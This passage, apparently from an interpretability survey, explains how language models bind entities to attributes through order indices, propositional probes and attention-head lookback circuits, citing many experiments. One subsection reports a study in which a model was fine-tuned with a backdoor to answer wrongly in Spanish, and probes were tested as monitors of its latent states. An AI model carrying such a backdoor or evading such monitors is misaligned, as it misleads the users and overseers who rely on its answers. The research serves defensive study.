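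In the three examples that Dai and colleagues print for this type of text, 15 of the 18 pushes gave exactly the expected object and the other three were off by one, though these examples are illustrations and don't establish a success rate. On average over 1,000 contexts for each of six relations, each object's score rose and then fell as the push increased, peaking at roughly the number of steps that matched the object's place in the list. Dai and colleagues attribute the misses to the continuous scale. Each index occupies a range along the direction, so a fixed-size step sometimes stays within a range and sometimes jumps over one.

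A second version of the intervention is closer to a mean intervention. It takes the average difference between boxes in place *k* and boxes in first place, keeps only the part of the difference that lies in the order subspace, and adds it to the state for the first box:

*x*\* = *x* + α *B*ᵀ mean(*Bx_k* − *Bx*₀)

Here *B* projects a state onto the leading components and α sets the strength. Shifting activations this way produced the same pattern of answers. Shifts along the order direction had similar effects in Llama3-8B, Qwen1.5-7B, Pythia-6.9B and the fine-tuned model Float-7B.

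Feng and Steinhardt edited the names and countries in the context, while Dai and colleagues edited the box in the question. Their 2024 experiments therefore show that the model uses an order index to look up an answer, but they don't show that this index is the same as the tag stored beside the answer. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that they never directly observed the two interacting.

They also found that a matching order index on an object and a box does not prove that the text puts one inside the other. In one set of texts, the objects and boxes were only mentioned near each other, as things "scattered around", and the text didn't say that anything was inside anything else. The positions of objects and boxes along the order direction were still strongly correlated, only slightly less than in the original texts. The order index is better understood as a numbering that the model applies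 to whatever it reads, and can then use to match an object with a box.

### Token position and order of introduction

An order index is consistent with position independence because order of introduction counts only the people, boxes or pairs, whereas token position counts every token from the start of the text. If context A began with "As everyone in the office knows", every name and country would move to a later position, but Alice would still be the first person and Bob the second.

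The two experiments also intervene at different times. Feng and Steinhardt change the rotations after the model has read the text and written a tag into each hidden state. Moving Alice's state to Bob's position moves the tag too, so Alice still has the index for the first person. Their test shows that the model doesn't find the pair by its current position, but it would give the same result however the model had worked out the tags, even by counting tokens.

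Dai and colleagues separately tested whether the states track token position instead of box order. They put filler such as "I will find out that" in front of the text, which moves every later token without changing the order of the boxes. The value along the order direction correlated strongly with order and almost not at all with the length of the filler. They also repeated stock sentences so that boxes with different order indices were at the same token position, and the states were still arranged by order.

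A further test inserted a run of interjections ("ah, ah") after the first pair instead of putting filler at the beginning. If the direction encoded token position, shifting one step along it from the first box should now point to an interjection. The model still chose the second object, much as it had without the interjections. Token position therefore does not determine the lookup, though order of introduction can still determine the tag.

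### Tests from 2026

These results come from older models, LLaMA-30B and Llama2-7B, both from 2023. Newer work has repeated the basic idea in other settings.

Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, trained small networks from scratch on sequences of the form entity, attribute, entity, attribute, query. The query repeats one of the two entities, and the network must give the attribute that followed it. They averaged the hidden state at the query over many prompts that asked about the first entity, and did the same for the second. To swap the averages on a question about the first entity, they subtracted its average from the hidden state and added the other. They estimated the averages on half of the entities and tested them on the other half, so the averages could not have worked by encoding particular entities.

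The exchange made the network give the other entity's attribute in 100% of cases, both in a transformer with the architecture of GPT-2 small and in a multilayer perceptron, a simpler kind of network without attention. The variety of the training data mattered more than the architecture. The exchange worked 23% of the time when the vocabulary had only five words, and 44% of the time when every word appeared in training only as an entity or only as an attribute.

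These networks learned only this task, so the result shows that training on binding can produce such a code, but not that large pretrained models use it. The swap also can't separate order from token position, because the first entity is always the first token and the second entity is always the third token.

Zhou (2026), in *The Geometry of Contextual Relations*, tests both points in the pretrained models Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B, using texts that list what people eat. Zhou measures how the hidden state at the last token of the prompt changes when the question switches from one person to another, and averages this change over many lists. With two people, the change pointed in nearly the same direction for new names, with mean cosines of 0.93, 0.88 and 0.92 in the three models. When Zhou reversed the order of the two facts and kept the same pair of questions, the direction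 reversed too, with cosines of −0.93, −0.82 and −0.85, whereas a code for the names would have kept its direction.

Zhou then added the averaged change to questions about new lists of four facts. For example, if a new list begins with Petra eating buckwheat and Freya eating amaranth, adding the vector from the first fact to the second should change the answer about Petra to "amaranth". Qwen gave the intended food 84.1% of the time, Gemma 53.9% and Llama 36.2%, while random directions of the same length produced it at most 0.01% of the time. Replacing the state with the model's own state for the other question worked in more than 90% of cases in all three models. So in Llama, one vector shared across contexts misses most of what distinguishes the two questions at that point.

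At least for these questions, the index seems to number facts rather than people. In "Alice and Bob eat the apple. Carol eats the pear.", Carol is the third person but belongs to the second fact. A vector that indexed her as part of the second fact moved the answer as intended in 65.3% of cases in Qwen, 34.0% in Gemma and 12.1% in Llama, while one that indexed her as the third name never did. The earlier studies used simple texts in which the two numberings always agree, so those studies could not have shown which one the model uses.

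Zhou's measurements also show where the answer replaces the index. In Gemma, the shared vector worked in 44.3% of cases at layer 22 and in none at layer 23. When Zhou transplanted a whole hidden state from another list at layer 23, the model's answer began with the first token of that list's food 67.0% of the time. One answer was "baked apple crumble", in which "baked" came from one list and the rest from the other. From about this depth, the states also line up with the output directions of their answers. A vocabulary lens should therefore start to show the food here, after the model has used the index to find it.

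Models appear to learn the order index during training. In OLMo-2-7B, after 5 billion training tokens, the change between two questions kept its direction when the facts swapped places (cosine 0.98), as if the model coded questions by name. By 42 billion tokens, the direction reversed (cosine −0.61), although the model still answered only half of the questions correctly.

These findings come from short, mostly templated texts, and models use more than order. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) found in *Mixing Mechanisms* that a purely positional account fits poorly in long lists. A single index also can't identify the right attribute when each person has several. If Sean was born in Phoenix and lives in Perm, while Jose was born in Austin and lives in Berlin, an index for Jose fits both Austin and Berlin.

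Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2026), in *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models*, found two indices in texts like this, one for the order of the person and one for the order of the relation. They fitted a regression to predict both indices from the hidden states at the cities in layer 15 of Llama3-8B-Instruct. Two to five directions were enough for a nearly perfect fit, and in a plot of the leading two, the cities formed a rough grid with a separate cell for each combination of person and relation. Moving a city's hidden state away from its cell lowered the model's score for that city as an answer. Perturbing the states within these directions also reduced accuracy sharply, while perturbing them in random directions had little or no effect. Qwen3-8B had a similar grid. In both models, the hidden state at "Berlin" would encode something like "second person, second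 relation", which specifies where Jose lives only in combination with information about which person and which relation came second.

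## What attribute probes miss, and how a probe can be made to report pairs

An attribute probe can miss a binding tag even when the hidden state it reads contains one. Consider a linear country probe that has a direction *u_i* for each country *i* and picks the country whose direction has the highest dot product with the hidden state. Under the additive code, the score for country *i* at the word "France" is

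context A: *u_i* · *f*(France) + *u_i* · *b*(0)

context B: *u_i* · *f*(France) + *u_i* · *b*(1)

The tag changes the score, but the probe still outputs France in both contexts unless the tag strongly favours another country. For the same reason, it outputs Thailand at "Thailand". The probe therefore outputs France and Thailand in both contexts, without showing which entity is paired with which country.

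As with a lens, a person could work out the pairing from the text by matching each country to the nearest name before it. But this method fails for "Alice and Bob live in France and Thailand respectively", where Bob is the nearest name before both countries.

A country probe should find nothing at "Alice". In context A this is weak evidence about binding, because France comes later and attention heads only use earlier tokens. A better test would put the country first, as in "France is where Alice lives." If the model stores only a shared tag at the name, the hidden state there is *f*(Alice) + *b*(0) whatever the country is, so a probe could not recover the country from it. If the model instead copies the country into that state, which would be direct binding, a probe trained there could recover it. A country probe could also succeed at the end of a question about Alice, once the model has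 retrieved the answer.

### Earlier probes of entity state

Probes had recovered facts about particular entities before anyone described binding IDs. Li, Nye and Andreas (2021), in *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models*, studied BART and T5, two transformers with an encoder that reads the text in both directions. One of their datasets, Alchemy, lists the contents of several beakers and then gives instructions to drain, pour or mix them. For each beaker, they averaged the encoder's hidden states over its initial description, such as "the first beaker has 2 green", and trained a linear probe to predict the beaker's final contents from that average.

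The probe was right for 75.0% of beakers in BART and 75.5% in T5. Guessing that nothing had changed was right for 62.7%, and probes on untrained networks were right for 64.9%. The probe got every beaker right in only 7.6% of texts for BART and 14.3% for T5. On texts from TextWorld, a simulated adventure game, it was right for over 95% of entities, but always guessing the most common state was right for 81.8%.

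These results are consistent with the account of attribute probes above, because Li and colleagues chose which tokens the probe read for each beaker. The probe therefore had to predict only the contents, not which beaker held them. In TextWorld the choice of tokens hardly mattered, and reading facts about one entity from mentions of another lowered performance by only 1–3%. But there the probe also received a sentence such as "the chest is open" and predicted whether it was true, so it was still given the entity.

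The Alchemy results show that models can store an entity's attributes where the entity is described. When Li and colleagues tried to read a beaker's contents from another beaker's description, the probe barely beat the 32.4% accuracy of always guessing the most frequent final state. The final contents were therefore mostly stored at the beaker's own description, which looks more like direct binding than a shared tag. An encoder can do this because its state at an early word can include information from later sentences. A model that processes each word using only earlier words would have to store the updated contents somewhere else.

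Finding this information in a model doesn't show that the model uses it. *Efficient and Interpretable Neural Models for Entity Tracking* (2022) evaluated models by their predictions, and the results suggested that the models either don't capture the state of the world or don't use it. Li and colleagues found that changing the information does affect output, at least in Alchemy. They took a text in which one beaker ends up empty and replaced the model's hidden states at a second beaker's description with those from a text in which the second beaker is empty. BART then wrote instructions consistent with both beakers being empty 57.7% of the time, up from 20.4%. T5's rate rose from 37.9% to 75.4%.

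### What high accuracy does not prove

A probe can also do well by learning the task itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019) tested this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, using probes for parts of speech on ELMo, an older language model. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word occurred. Nothing about English predicts these tags, so a probe has to memorise each word's tag.

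A linear probe was 97.2% accurate on the real parts of speech and 71.2% on the random ones. A small neural network was about as accurate on the real ones, at 97.3%, but reached 92.8% on the random ones. Hewitt and Liang call the gap between the two accuracies selectivity. It was 26.0 points for the linear probe and 4.5 for the network, so the network's accuracy on the real ones is much weaker evidence that ELMo represents parts of speech.

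A country probe would have no selectivity on a similar test. If the country labels were shuffled, so that every "France" counted as Peru and every "Peru" as Japan, a new probe could learn them as well as the real ones, because in both cases the label depends only on the word. Perfect accuracy would therefore show only that the hidden state identifies the word "France", which the input already does.

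A pairing is harder to memorise. France belongs to Alice in some texts and to Bob in others, so if the texts are balanced, a probe can't get the answer from the words alone. The more serious worry is that it might read only position. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) studies which hidden states from a chain of reasoning help a model when researchers patch them in. It controls for position by shuffling the real labels among states at the same position. A probe that reads only position would do no better with the real labels than with the shuffled ones. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat this control. Researchers could apply the same control to a binding probe by shuffling labels among countries in the same slot.

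Control tasks are also an imperfect measure of how much a probe learns by itself. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) used prompts in place of a separate classifier and got 74.48% accuracy on random parts of speech, only 19.80 points below its accuracy on the real ones. By this gap, called selectivity, it was the worst of the probes compared, but another test in the same paper suggested the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that all the accuracy on a control task comes from the probe. Hidden states encode which word is present, and this helps with any task that assigns labels to words, even random labels.

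### Assembling facts from probes

Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024), in *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes*, built a probe that outputs facts such as LivesIn(Alice, Laos). They worked with Tulu-2-13B, a version of Llama 2 trained to follow instructions. Their texts describe two people, each with a country, an occupation and a favourite food. With 60 names, 16 countries, 14 occupations and 41 foods, there are 4,260 possible facts. A single classifier would need an output for each fact, so the probe finds the names and attributes separately and then pairs them.

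**Attribute probes.** There is one probe for each of the four domains, names included. To get the direction for France, they average the hidden states that represent France at layer 20 of 40 and subtract the average over all countries. If no country's dot product exceeds a threshold, the probe reports no country at that token. Under the additive code, this recipe removes the tags. If every country appears equally often in each slot, each country's average contains the same mixture of *b*(0) and *b*(1), and the subtraction leaves

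*u_i* = *f*(*i*) − mean *f*

**The binding subspace.** Next they look for the directions that carry the tags. They start from texts such as "John lives in Spain. Mary lives in Singapore." and move the tags of the two pairs to their midpoint, so that the model can no longer match each person to the right country. They then perturb the name states using a vector *x* and the country states using a vector *y*. *F*(*x*, *y*) is the probability that the model gives the right country, averaged over both people and 20 texts.

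Changing only the names should not help, because the countries still have identical tags, and changing only the countries fails for the same reason. *F* should respond only when *x* and *y* are both present and match in the way the model uses for lookup. For small perturbations this gives

*F*(*x*, *y*) ≈ *F*(0, 0) + *x*ᵀ*Hy*, where *H_ij* = ∂²*F* / ∂*x_i* ∂*y_j*

The matrix *H* therefore records which directions at names go with which directions at countries. A singular value decomposition, *H* = *USV*ᵀ, sorts these into matched pairs, from strongest effect to weakest. Feng and colleagues keep the top 50 directions out of 5,120.

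A probe fitted to labels can find structure that has no causal role in the model. The method avoids this risk because *H* comes from changes in the model's answers. In *Gradient descent finds parametric manifolds*, the blogger jackransome used probes to find a clear structure for order indices, but interventions showed that it was not causally relevant. Feng and colleagues also checked their subspace by swapping only that part of two people's hidden states. *H* came from texts with two people, but in texts with three, the swaps exchanged the people's countries even when they involved the third person. Random subspaces of any size failed to swap the binding without also swapping the content.

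**Similarity between tokens.** The similarity of two hidden states *Z_s* and *Z_t*, which they take from layer 15, is

*d*(*s*, *t*) = *Z_s*ᵀ *U S*² *U*ᵀ *Z_t*

using only the top 50 directions. With a single direction of strength 1, this would be the product of the two states' coordinates along it. If Alice and France are at +1 and Bob and Thailand at −1, France has a similarity of 1 with Alice and −1 with Bob. In context B, France is at −1 and goes with Bob. The score therefore supplies the multiplication needed to compare two tags.

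The name probe first finds all the names in the text. For each country, food or occupation that the other probes find, the procedure picks the name with the highest similarity and outputs the pair as a fact. The attribute's type determines the relation, so a country always means that the person lives there.

### How well the pairing works

Feng and colleagues made three versions of their texts. They filled in templates to make the simplest version, then had GPT-3.5-turbo rewrite each text as a short story and translate the stories into Spanish. The attribute directions come only from the template version.

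They measured how often the probe recovered exactly the right six facts. They also computed the Jaccard index, which is the number of facts in both the probe's list and the correct list, divided by the number in either. For comparison, they asked the model about each fact directly and restricted its answers to the relevant domain. Each cell below gives the exact-match rate and then the Jaccard index.

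| Method | Templates | Stories | Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking the model | 1.00, 1.00 | 0.93, 0.98 | 0.40, 0.78 |
| Propositional probe | 0.97, 0.99 | 0.55, 0.90 | 0.26, 0.78 |
| Propositional probe with a random subspace | 0.00, 0.33 | 0.00, 0.32 | 0.00, 0.29 |

The bottom row shows that attribute probes can find the right values without identifying which person each belongs to. On the templates, the probes for names, countries, foods and occupations each found the right set of values in 99% to 100% of texts. But when the method used a random subspace to pair them, it never recovered all six facts. Its Jaccard index was 0.33, the same as if it had assigned every attribute to one person, which would get three facts right out of the nine that appear in either the predicted or the correct list.

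Replacing the random subspace with the binding subspace raised the exact-match rate from 0.00 to 0.97, with the same attribute probes. The hidden states therefore already contained the pairing in a form that linear projections and one multiplication could recover, although nobody had trained the attribute probes to output it.

On the stories and the Spanish texts, more of the loss seems to come from errors in finding the attributes than from errors in pairing them. In the stories, the attribute probes found the right names in 99% of texts, countries in 92%, foods in 85% and occupations in 88%. If their errors were independent, all four would be right in about 68% of texts, and the full method got everything right in 55%. In Spanish, the same calculation gives 35%, against 26% for the full method, and the food probe did worst at 58%. The real errors may well not be independent, which could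 change how the loss divides between finding and pairing.

The transfer to new kinds of text is a little less impressive than it looks. The probes' directions came from templates, but Feng and colleagues chose the thresholds using separate samples of the stories and translations, as they explain in an appendix.

### When the model gives a wrong answer

If the hidden states record the text correctly and a later step distorts the answer, a probe could be more accurate than the model's output. Feng and colleagues tried three ways to cause such a distortion.

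In one, they put "Always answer the opposite." in front of the text. With this prefix, asking the model recovered all six facts in only 4% to 7% of texts, depending on the version. The probe's scores barely changed, at 0.98 on the templates, 0.55 on the stories and 0.24 in Spanish. The prefix comes before the names and countries, so it could have changed the hidden states there, but it evidently didn't disturb the pairing much. This is an easy case, though, because the model may be following an instruction about how to answer.

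They also fine-tuned the model to answer wrongly whenever the text was in Spanish, as a simple backdoor. The model's answers were then never right (a Jaccard index of 0.00). The probe's index fell from 0.78 to 0.68, which corresponds to roughly five of the six facts if it reports six, so the hidden states still held much of the correct pairing. But the probe got all the facts right in only 9% of texts, down from 26% before the fine-tuning, so a monitor that needs the whole set would usually be wrong.

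The last test was on gender bias. A text might say that a nurse lives in Singapore and a CEO in Canada, that the person in Singapore is male, and that the person in Canada is female. The model tended to follow the stereotype when asked about the CEO's gender. Feng and colleagues then probed whether the token for the CEO was more similar to "male" or to "female" in the binding subspace. The probe's result was less biased than the model's answer, but still biased. They conclude that stereotypes influence both how the model binds the facts and how it answers questions about them. A binding probe can't correct bias in the binding itself, because that binding is what it reads.

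### Limits of propositional probes

The lookup assigns every attribute it finds to someone, even a country where none of the people in the text live. A high similarity also doesn't prove that the text states a relation, since order indices can match for objects and boxes that are only scattered near each other.

The similarity score is also noisier than you'd expect from the swapping experiments. With three people, it didn't clearly separate the second from the third. Feng and colleagues suspect that some of the 50 directions are unrelated to binding, which would do no harm in a swap but would add noise to a comparison.

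Order also affects the probe's score but doesn't fully determine it. In texts that end with "the former likes cheese, whereas the latter likes spinach", the probe matched both references to the right person, even when "the latter" came first. Long phrases between a name and its country didn't hurt the probe either, but it did poorly when one pair was nested inside another. The model's own answers also became less reliable when the information came in an unusual order, so the problem may lie partly in the model's binding rather than in the probe.

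Finally, the method allows only one relation for each type of attribute. If Jose was born in Austin and lives in Berlin, the output would not distinguish his birthplace from his home.

The person and relation indices that Dai and colleagues described in 2026 could fill this gap. To test how the model uses these indices, they asked it questions of the form "given like Sean to Perm, Jose to?", where Perm is the city Sean lives in. They shifted the relation index at the example city by one step, which should make the model retrieve Jose's city under the next relation. In Llama3-8B-Instruct, the original answer's score fell and the expected new answer's score rose in all five kinds of text they tried. The model therefore uses the relation index, but an attribute probe at "Berlin" would return only the city, because its training data labels only the city.

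The same choice of label arises for texts in which objects move between boxes. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) trains some probes to detect whether an object appears in the text and others to detect whether that object is in the queried box. Both kinds read the hidden state at the last token.

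## Tracing the attention heads that match a pointer and fetch the answer

If hidden states carry binding tags, some part of the model has to compare them, because the tag at "France" only matters in relation to the tag for Alice. Attention heads can make this comparison, since each attention score is the dot product of vectors from two positions. The unembedding processes each position separately, so it can't compare tags.

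The toy hidden state used earlier to explain lenses has coordinates for France, Thailand and slot. In context A, the states at the two countries are

France: (2, 0, +1)

Thailand: (0, 2, −1)

Suppose that a head's keys contain only the slot coordinate and its values contain only the two country coordinates. A question about Alice produces a query for slot +1 with a scale of 2. The scores are then 2 × (+1) = 2 at "France" and 2 × (−1) = −2 at "Thailand", and softmax turns them into the weights

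*e*² / (*e*² + *e*⁻²) ≈ 0.98 and *e*⁻² / (*e*² + *e*⁻²) ≈ 0.02

The head copies a country only at this step. It collects 0.98 × (2, 0) + 0.02 × (0, 2), or about (1.96, 0.04). The simplest toy unembedding turns this into scores of 1.96 for "France" and 0.04 for "Thailand". A question about Bob reverses the query, and therefore the weights and the answer. In context B the countries swap slots, so the query for Alice fetches Thailand.

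The head multiplies the slot in the query by the slot in the key, which no weighted sum of the two tags can reproduce. The scale of the query also matters, because at a scale of 0.5 the attention weights would be 0.73 and 0.27, and the head would fetch a blend of the two countries.

*Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* trained single attention heads on a task much like this one. Each of 16 items had two hidden features and one of ten labels, and the query had the two features of one item but no label. In most settings the heads gave the right label 99% of the time. Swapping the features in the keys of two items moved all the attention from the original item to the other one, while swapping random directions moved much less.

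### Two ways to find the heads

A language model can have hundreds of heads or more, and looking for ones that attend to the right answer is an unreliable way to find those that matter. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026) used prompts that say where two people live and then begin to repeat one of the facts. In Pythia 1B, the five heads that its screen ranked highest put about 0.30 to 0.40 of their attention on the correct city, but also 0.20 to 0.34 on the other one. Their main function was to attend to the marker at the start of the text. (Pythia 1B is also poor at this task, and its top prediction was the correct city only 49.0% of the time.)

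Path patching tests whether one part of a model affects the answer through another. An ordinary interchange intervention on a head lets the change spread to everything downstream. Path patching limits it to a single route, from a sender to a receiver. As *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) describes the procedure, one would apply it to context A like this:

1. Run the model on a question about Alice and on a question about Bob, and store the output of every head in both runs.
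2. Run the question about Alice again with the sender's output from the question about Bob. Hold all other heads at their original outputs, and record what the receiver would have computed from this altered input.
3. Run the question about Alice a last time, and change only the receiver, to the recorded value.

If the model now tends to answer for Bob, information about who the question is about passes from the sender to the receiver. The receiver can be a head's query, key or value, so the method can distinguish a change in which tokens the head attends to from a change in the information it takes from them.

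Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, extended the method to any set of paths and used it to test a well-known account of attention matching. After "Nathan and Mary went to the store. N", a model predicts "athan". In the simplest version of the account, an early head marks the first "athan" as coming after "N", and a later head at the second "N" matches that mark and copies the token. In a two-layer model, these paths explained only 28.2% of the later heads' effect on the model's loss, so a simple matching account can identify real components and still miss more than half of what they do. Adding paths through other early heads raised the share explained to 48.6%.

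Desiderata-based masking searches for a whole group of components at once. Davies, Nadeau and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering Variable Binding Circuitry with Desiderata*, looked for the parts of LLaMA-13B that fetch the value of *x* when the model works out an expression such as *x* + *y*. A desideratum is a set of triples, each with an original text, an alternate text and the answer that the model should give if the right components take their activations from the alternate text. Every component gets an adjustable weight *w* between 0 and 1, and its activation becomes

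*w* × (original activation) + (1 − *w*) × (alternate activation)

Training adjusts the weights to produce the desired answers, with a penalty that keeps the number of replaced components small. Afterwards each weight is rounded to 0 or 1.

Davies and colleagues used two desiderata. The answer should change to match the alternate text if that text has a different value for *x*, but stay the same if the text differs only in the operation, such as subtraction instead of addition. The method selected nine attention heads and one multilayer perceptron out of 1,640 components. Replacing them produced the desired answer in 84% of tests of the first kind and 82% of the second.

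With only the first desideratum, the method selected ten late multilayer perceptrons. They scored 93% on the first test and 11% on the second, probably because they carry the result of the sum. The choice of desiderata therefore determines whether the search finds components that fetch a value or components that hold the answer.

### A circuit for objects in boxes

Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, used both methods to study how LLaMA-7B finds an object in one of seven boxes. A typical text begins "The apple is in Box F, the computer is in Box Q" and ends "Box F contains the". They started from the heads that most directly affect the answer and worked backwards, looking for the heads that affect those. This produced a circuit with four groups of heads. In the order in which information moves through them, they are:

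- **Structure readers** (5 heads) work at the box's label in the description. They attend mainly to their own clause.
- **Position detectors** (20 heads) work at the label in the question and pick up information from the label's earlier mention.
- **Position transmitters** (7 heads) bring this information to the last token.
- **Value fetchers** (40 heads) also work at the last token. The transmitters' output changes their queries, so that they attend to the correct object and copy it.

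Prakash and colleagues used masks with three desiderata, one for each kind of information a group of heads might pass on. In their example, the original text puts a document in Box X, a pot in Box Y and a cross in Box Z, and asks about Box X. In the alternate text, Boxes A, B and C hold a book, a cup and a computer. The test replaces the heads' outputs on the original text with their outputs on the alternate text. If the heads carry the object itself, outputs from a question about Box B should make the model answer "cup". If they carry the box's label, outputs from a question about Box Y should produce "pot", even though Box Y isn't in the alternate text. If they carry the object's position, outputs from a question about Box C should produce "cross", the third object in the original.

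The masks picked out all 40 value fetchers as carrying the object, and 14 of the 20 detectors and 5 of the 7 transmitters as carrying position. The structure readers showed no effect in any of the three tests, so they are named only for their attention pattern.

"Position" here seems closer to an order index than to a count of tokens. In further tests on the transmitters, the model gave the answer predicted by position 35% of the time when the alternate text began with filler, and 38% when there were extra words between the object and its box. Adding another object and box at the start lowered the rate to 25%. Prakash and colleagues speculate that the model numbers the pairs from the start of the text. But changing "is in" to "is not in" for the relevant box lowered the rate to 18%, so the code also seems to depend on what the text says about the pair.

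The whole circuit has 72 heads, counting a head once for each group it belongs to. To measure the circuit's faithfulness, Prakash and colleagues replaced the output of every head outside it with that head's average output, then divided the resulting accuracy by the full model's. Guessing at random among seven objects would give an accuracy of 0.14.

| Model | Further training | Full model | Circuit alone | Faithfulness |
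|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | None | 0.66 | 0.66 | 1.00 |
| Vicuna-7B | Conversations | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.97 |
| Goat-7B | Arithmetic, with a small set of added weights | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.89 |
| FLoat-7B | Arithmetic, with all weights | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.88 |

The circuit had a faithfulness of 1.00, while random circuits of the same size scored 0.00 to 0.01. But the model must have other heads that contribute, or backups that become active when the usual ones fail, because removing heads from the full model reduced accuracy less than removing them from the circuit. Without the value fetchers, accuracy fell to 0.00 in the circuit and 0.19 in the full model. Without the transmitters, it fell to 0.02 in the circuit and 0.23 in the full model.

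The table also shows that the circuit found in LLaMA-7B still accounts for most of the performance after fine-tuning. A new search in Goat-7B and FLoat-7B found larger circuits of 175 heads each, which included most of the original heads. The same four groups of heads had the same functions. To find what had improved, Prakash and colleagues moved activations from the fine-tuned models into LLaMA-7B on the same text. Moving only the value fetchers' outputs raised LLaMA-7B to the fine-tuned models' accuracy, and moving the transmitters' outputs also helped substantially. Training on arithmetic therefore seems to have strengthened an existing way of looking up objects.

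### Pointers, addresses and payloads

The box circuit shows which heads carry position to the end of the text. A later paper, *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025), tests more directly how the model matches that position with the one stored beside the answer, and calls this matching a lookback. The model first forms a reference, such as an order index, and attention copies it to two places. One copy, the address, sits beside the content the model may need later, called the payload. The other copy, the pointer, goes to the position where the model will need that content. There, an attention head turns the pointer into a query, matches it with the key made from the address, and fetches the payload. In the toy example, the slot at "France" is the address, France is the payload, and the slot in the question is the pointer.

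In their stories, Bob and Carla work in a restaurant. Bob fills an opaque bottle with beer, and then Carla fills an opaque cup with coffee. The model must say what Bob or Carla believes is in one of the containers. Bob believes the bottle contains beer, but he didn't see Carla fill the cup, so if the question is what he believes is in the cup, the correct answer is "unknown".

According to Prakash and colleagues, the model answers with two lookbacks in a row. For a question about Bob and the bottle, the pointer consists of the order indices for the first character and the first object. This pointer matches the address at "beer", but the payload it fetches is the order index for the first drink. The model then uses that index as the pointer for a second lookback, which fetches the word "beer".

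The main experiments ran Llama-3-70B-Instruct, which has 80 layers, on 80 pairs of stories per test. In one test, the original question is about Carla and the cup, so the answer is coffee, the second drink. The counterfactual story introduces Carla and the cup first and uses new drinks, so its answer is tea, the first drink. The researchers copied the hidden state at the final colon, just before the answer, from the counterfactual run into the original one.

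If that state already contains the answer, the model should output "tea". If it contains only an index for the first drink, the model should output "beer", which is the wrong answer to the original question and doesn't appear in the counterfactual story. When the researchers copied the state at any layer from 34 to 52, the model consistently output "beer". When they copied it after layer 56, the model output "tea" in all 80 cases. The second lookback therefore takes place between layers 52 and 56.

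They looked for the addresses using a counterfactual with the same two sentences in reverse order. "Beer" is the second drink in the counterfactual, so its hidden state there contains the same word with different indices. Exchanging the hidden states at the drinks made the model answer with the other drink, most reliably at layers 33 to 38.

Another test supports the idea that the pointer and address come from the same source. The researchers swapped the states at the characters and objects, where the indices originate. This should change the pointer and address together, so they should still match and leave the answer unchanged. The answer mostly did stay the same. When they held the states at the drinks fixed, so that only the pointer could change, the answer switched to the other drink at layers 20 to 34.

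When a story says that one character can observe the other, a third lookback seems to link that sentence to the question. Changing the visibility sentence alone had the expected effect at layers 10 to 23, and changing the later text alone had it after layer 31. Between those ranges, only changing both worked, which is consistent with each holding half of a match. The content of this lookback's payload is less certain, but Prakash and colleagues suspect it is the observed character's order index.

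The same pattern appeared in Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, but the experiments on those two models covered only whole hidden states, not the smaller subspaces that carry each index.

Another experiment changed where heads attend without moving any content. *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking* (2026) replaced only the attention weights in a group of heads with weights from a counterfactual prompt. This raised the score of "rabbit", the object that the new weights pointed to in the original prompt, by 6.79. In a second group, which fetches the answer, the same change raised the score of "rabbit" by 2.17 and lowered that of "egg", an object from the counterfactual prompt, by 0.29. The new weights changed which position the heads read from but did not bring in the counterfactual object.

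A similar pointer appears in a model that processes both images and text. In *How VLMs Plan What's Next* (2026), transplanting the hidden state at a colon transferred a pointer at layers 23 to 29, and the success rate peaked at 78.6% at layer 24.

### What a vocabulary lens would show at each stage

The belief experiments swapped hidden states and measured the effects, but did not apply a vocabulary lens to those states. The last column below is therefore a prediction based on the mechanism.

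| What the state holds | Where | Layers | What a lens would probably show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order indices of characters and objects | Names and containers | 20–34 | Words related to the name or container |
| Address, and the index of the drink | Each drink | 33–38 | The drink, but not whose it is |
| Pointer to the answer | Final colon | 34–52 | Perhaps drinks in general, with no reliable sign of the right one |
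| The answer | Final colon | After 56 | The right drink |

The evidence for the third row is indirect. The transplanted state made the model output "beer" instead of "tea", so the state can't have contained "tea" in a form that the later layers used. It could still have contained a weak trace of the word that a lens would pick up. The lens might also list drinks because the answer should be a drink, or list the word "first" if the index lay near that word's direction.

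A failure to find the answer with the logit lens at these layers would also be hard to interpret. Layers 34 to 52 are about 43% to 65% of the way through the model, and on the Mars prompt described earlier, the logit lens returned fragments at depths below about 58%. A fair test would need a lens that returns ordinary words at the same depth.

*Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) studied two heads in GPT-2 small that copy a country's name to the last token of a question about its capital. The more a head attended to the country, the more its output aligned with that country's row in the unembedding, with correlations of 0.77 and 0.90. These prompts did not test binding, but the results show that what a head copies can be readable as a word as soon as it arrives. Zhou's transplants in Gemma, where the food replaced the index, suggest the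 same for a bound pair.

A lens applied at the final token would therefore show the answer the model looked up, but not the match that selected it. One would have to examine the queries and keys, or intervene on them, to learn that the model had used Alice's tag to fetch "France".

### How far the circuits generalise

Nearly all of this evidence comes from short texts built from templates. The box texts contain seven objects, each a single token. The belief experiments used only stories that the model answered correctly, most with two characters. None of the three models answered consistently when stories had three characters and included visibility statements, which say who could see whom. Prakash and colleagues therefore traced the mechanism in three-character stories only without those statements, and only in Qwen. Many smaller models did badly even on the two-character stories. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct,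 for example, scored 0.72 without visibility statements and 0.31 with them.

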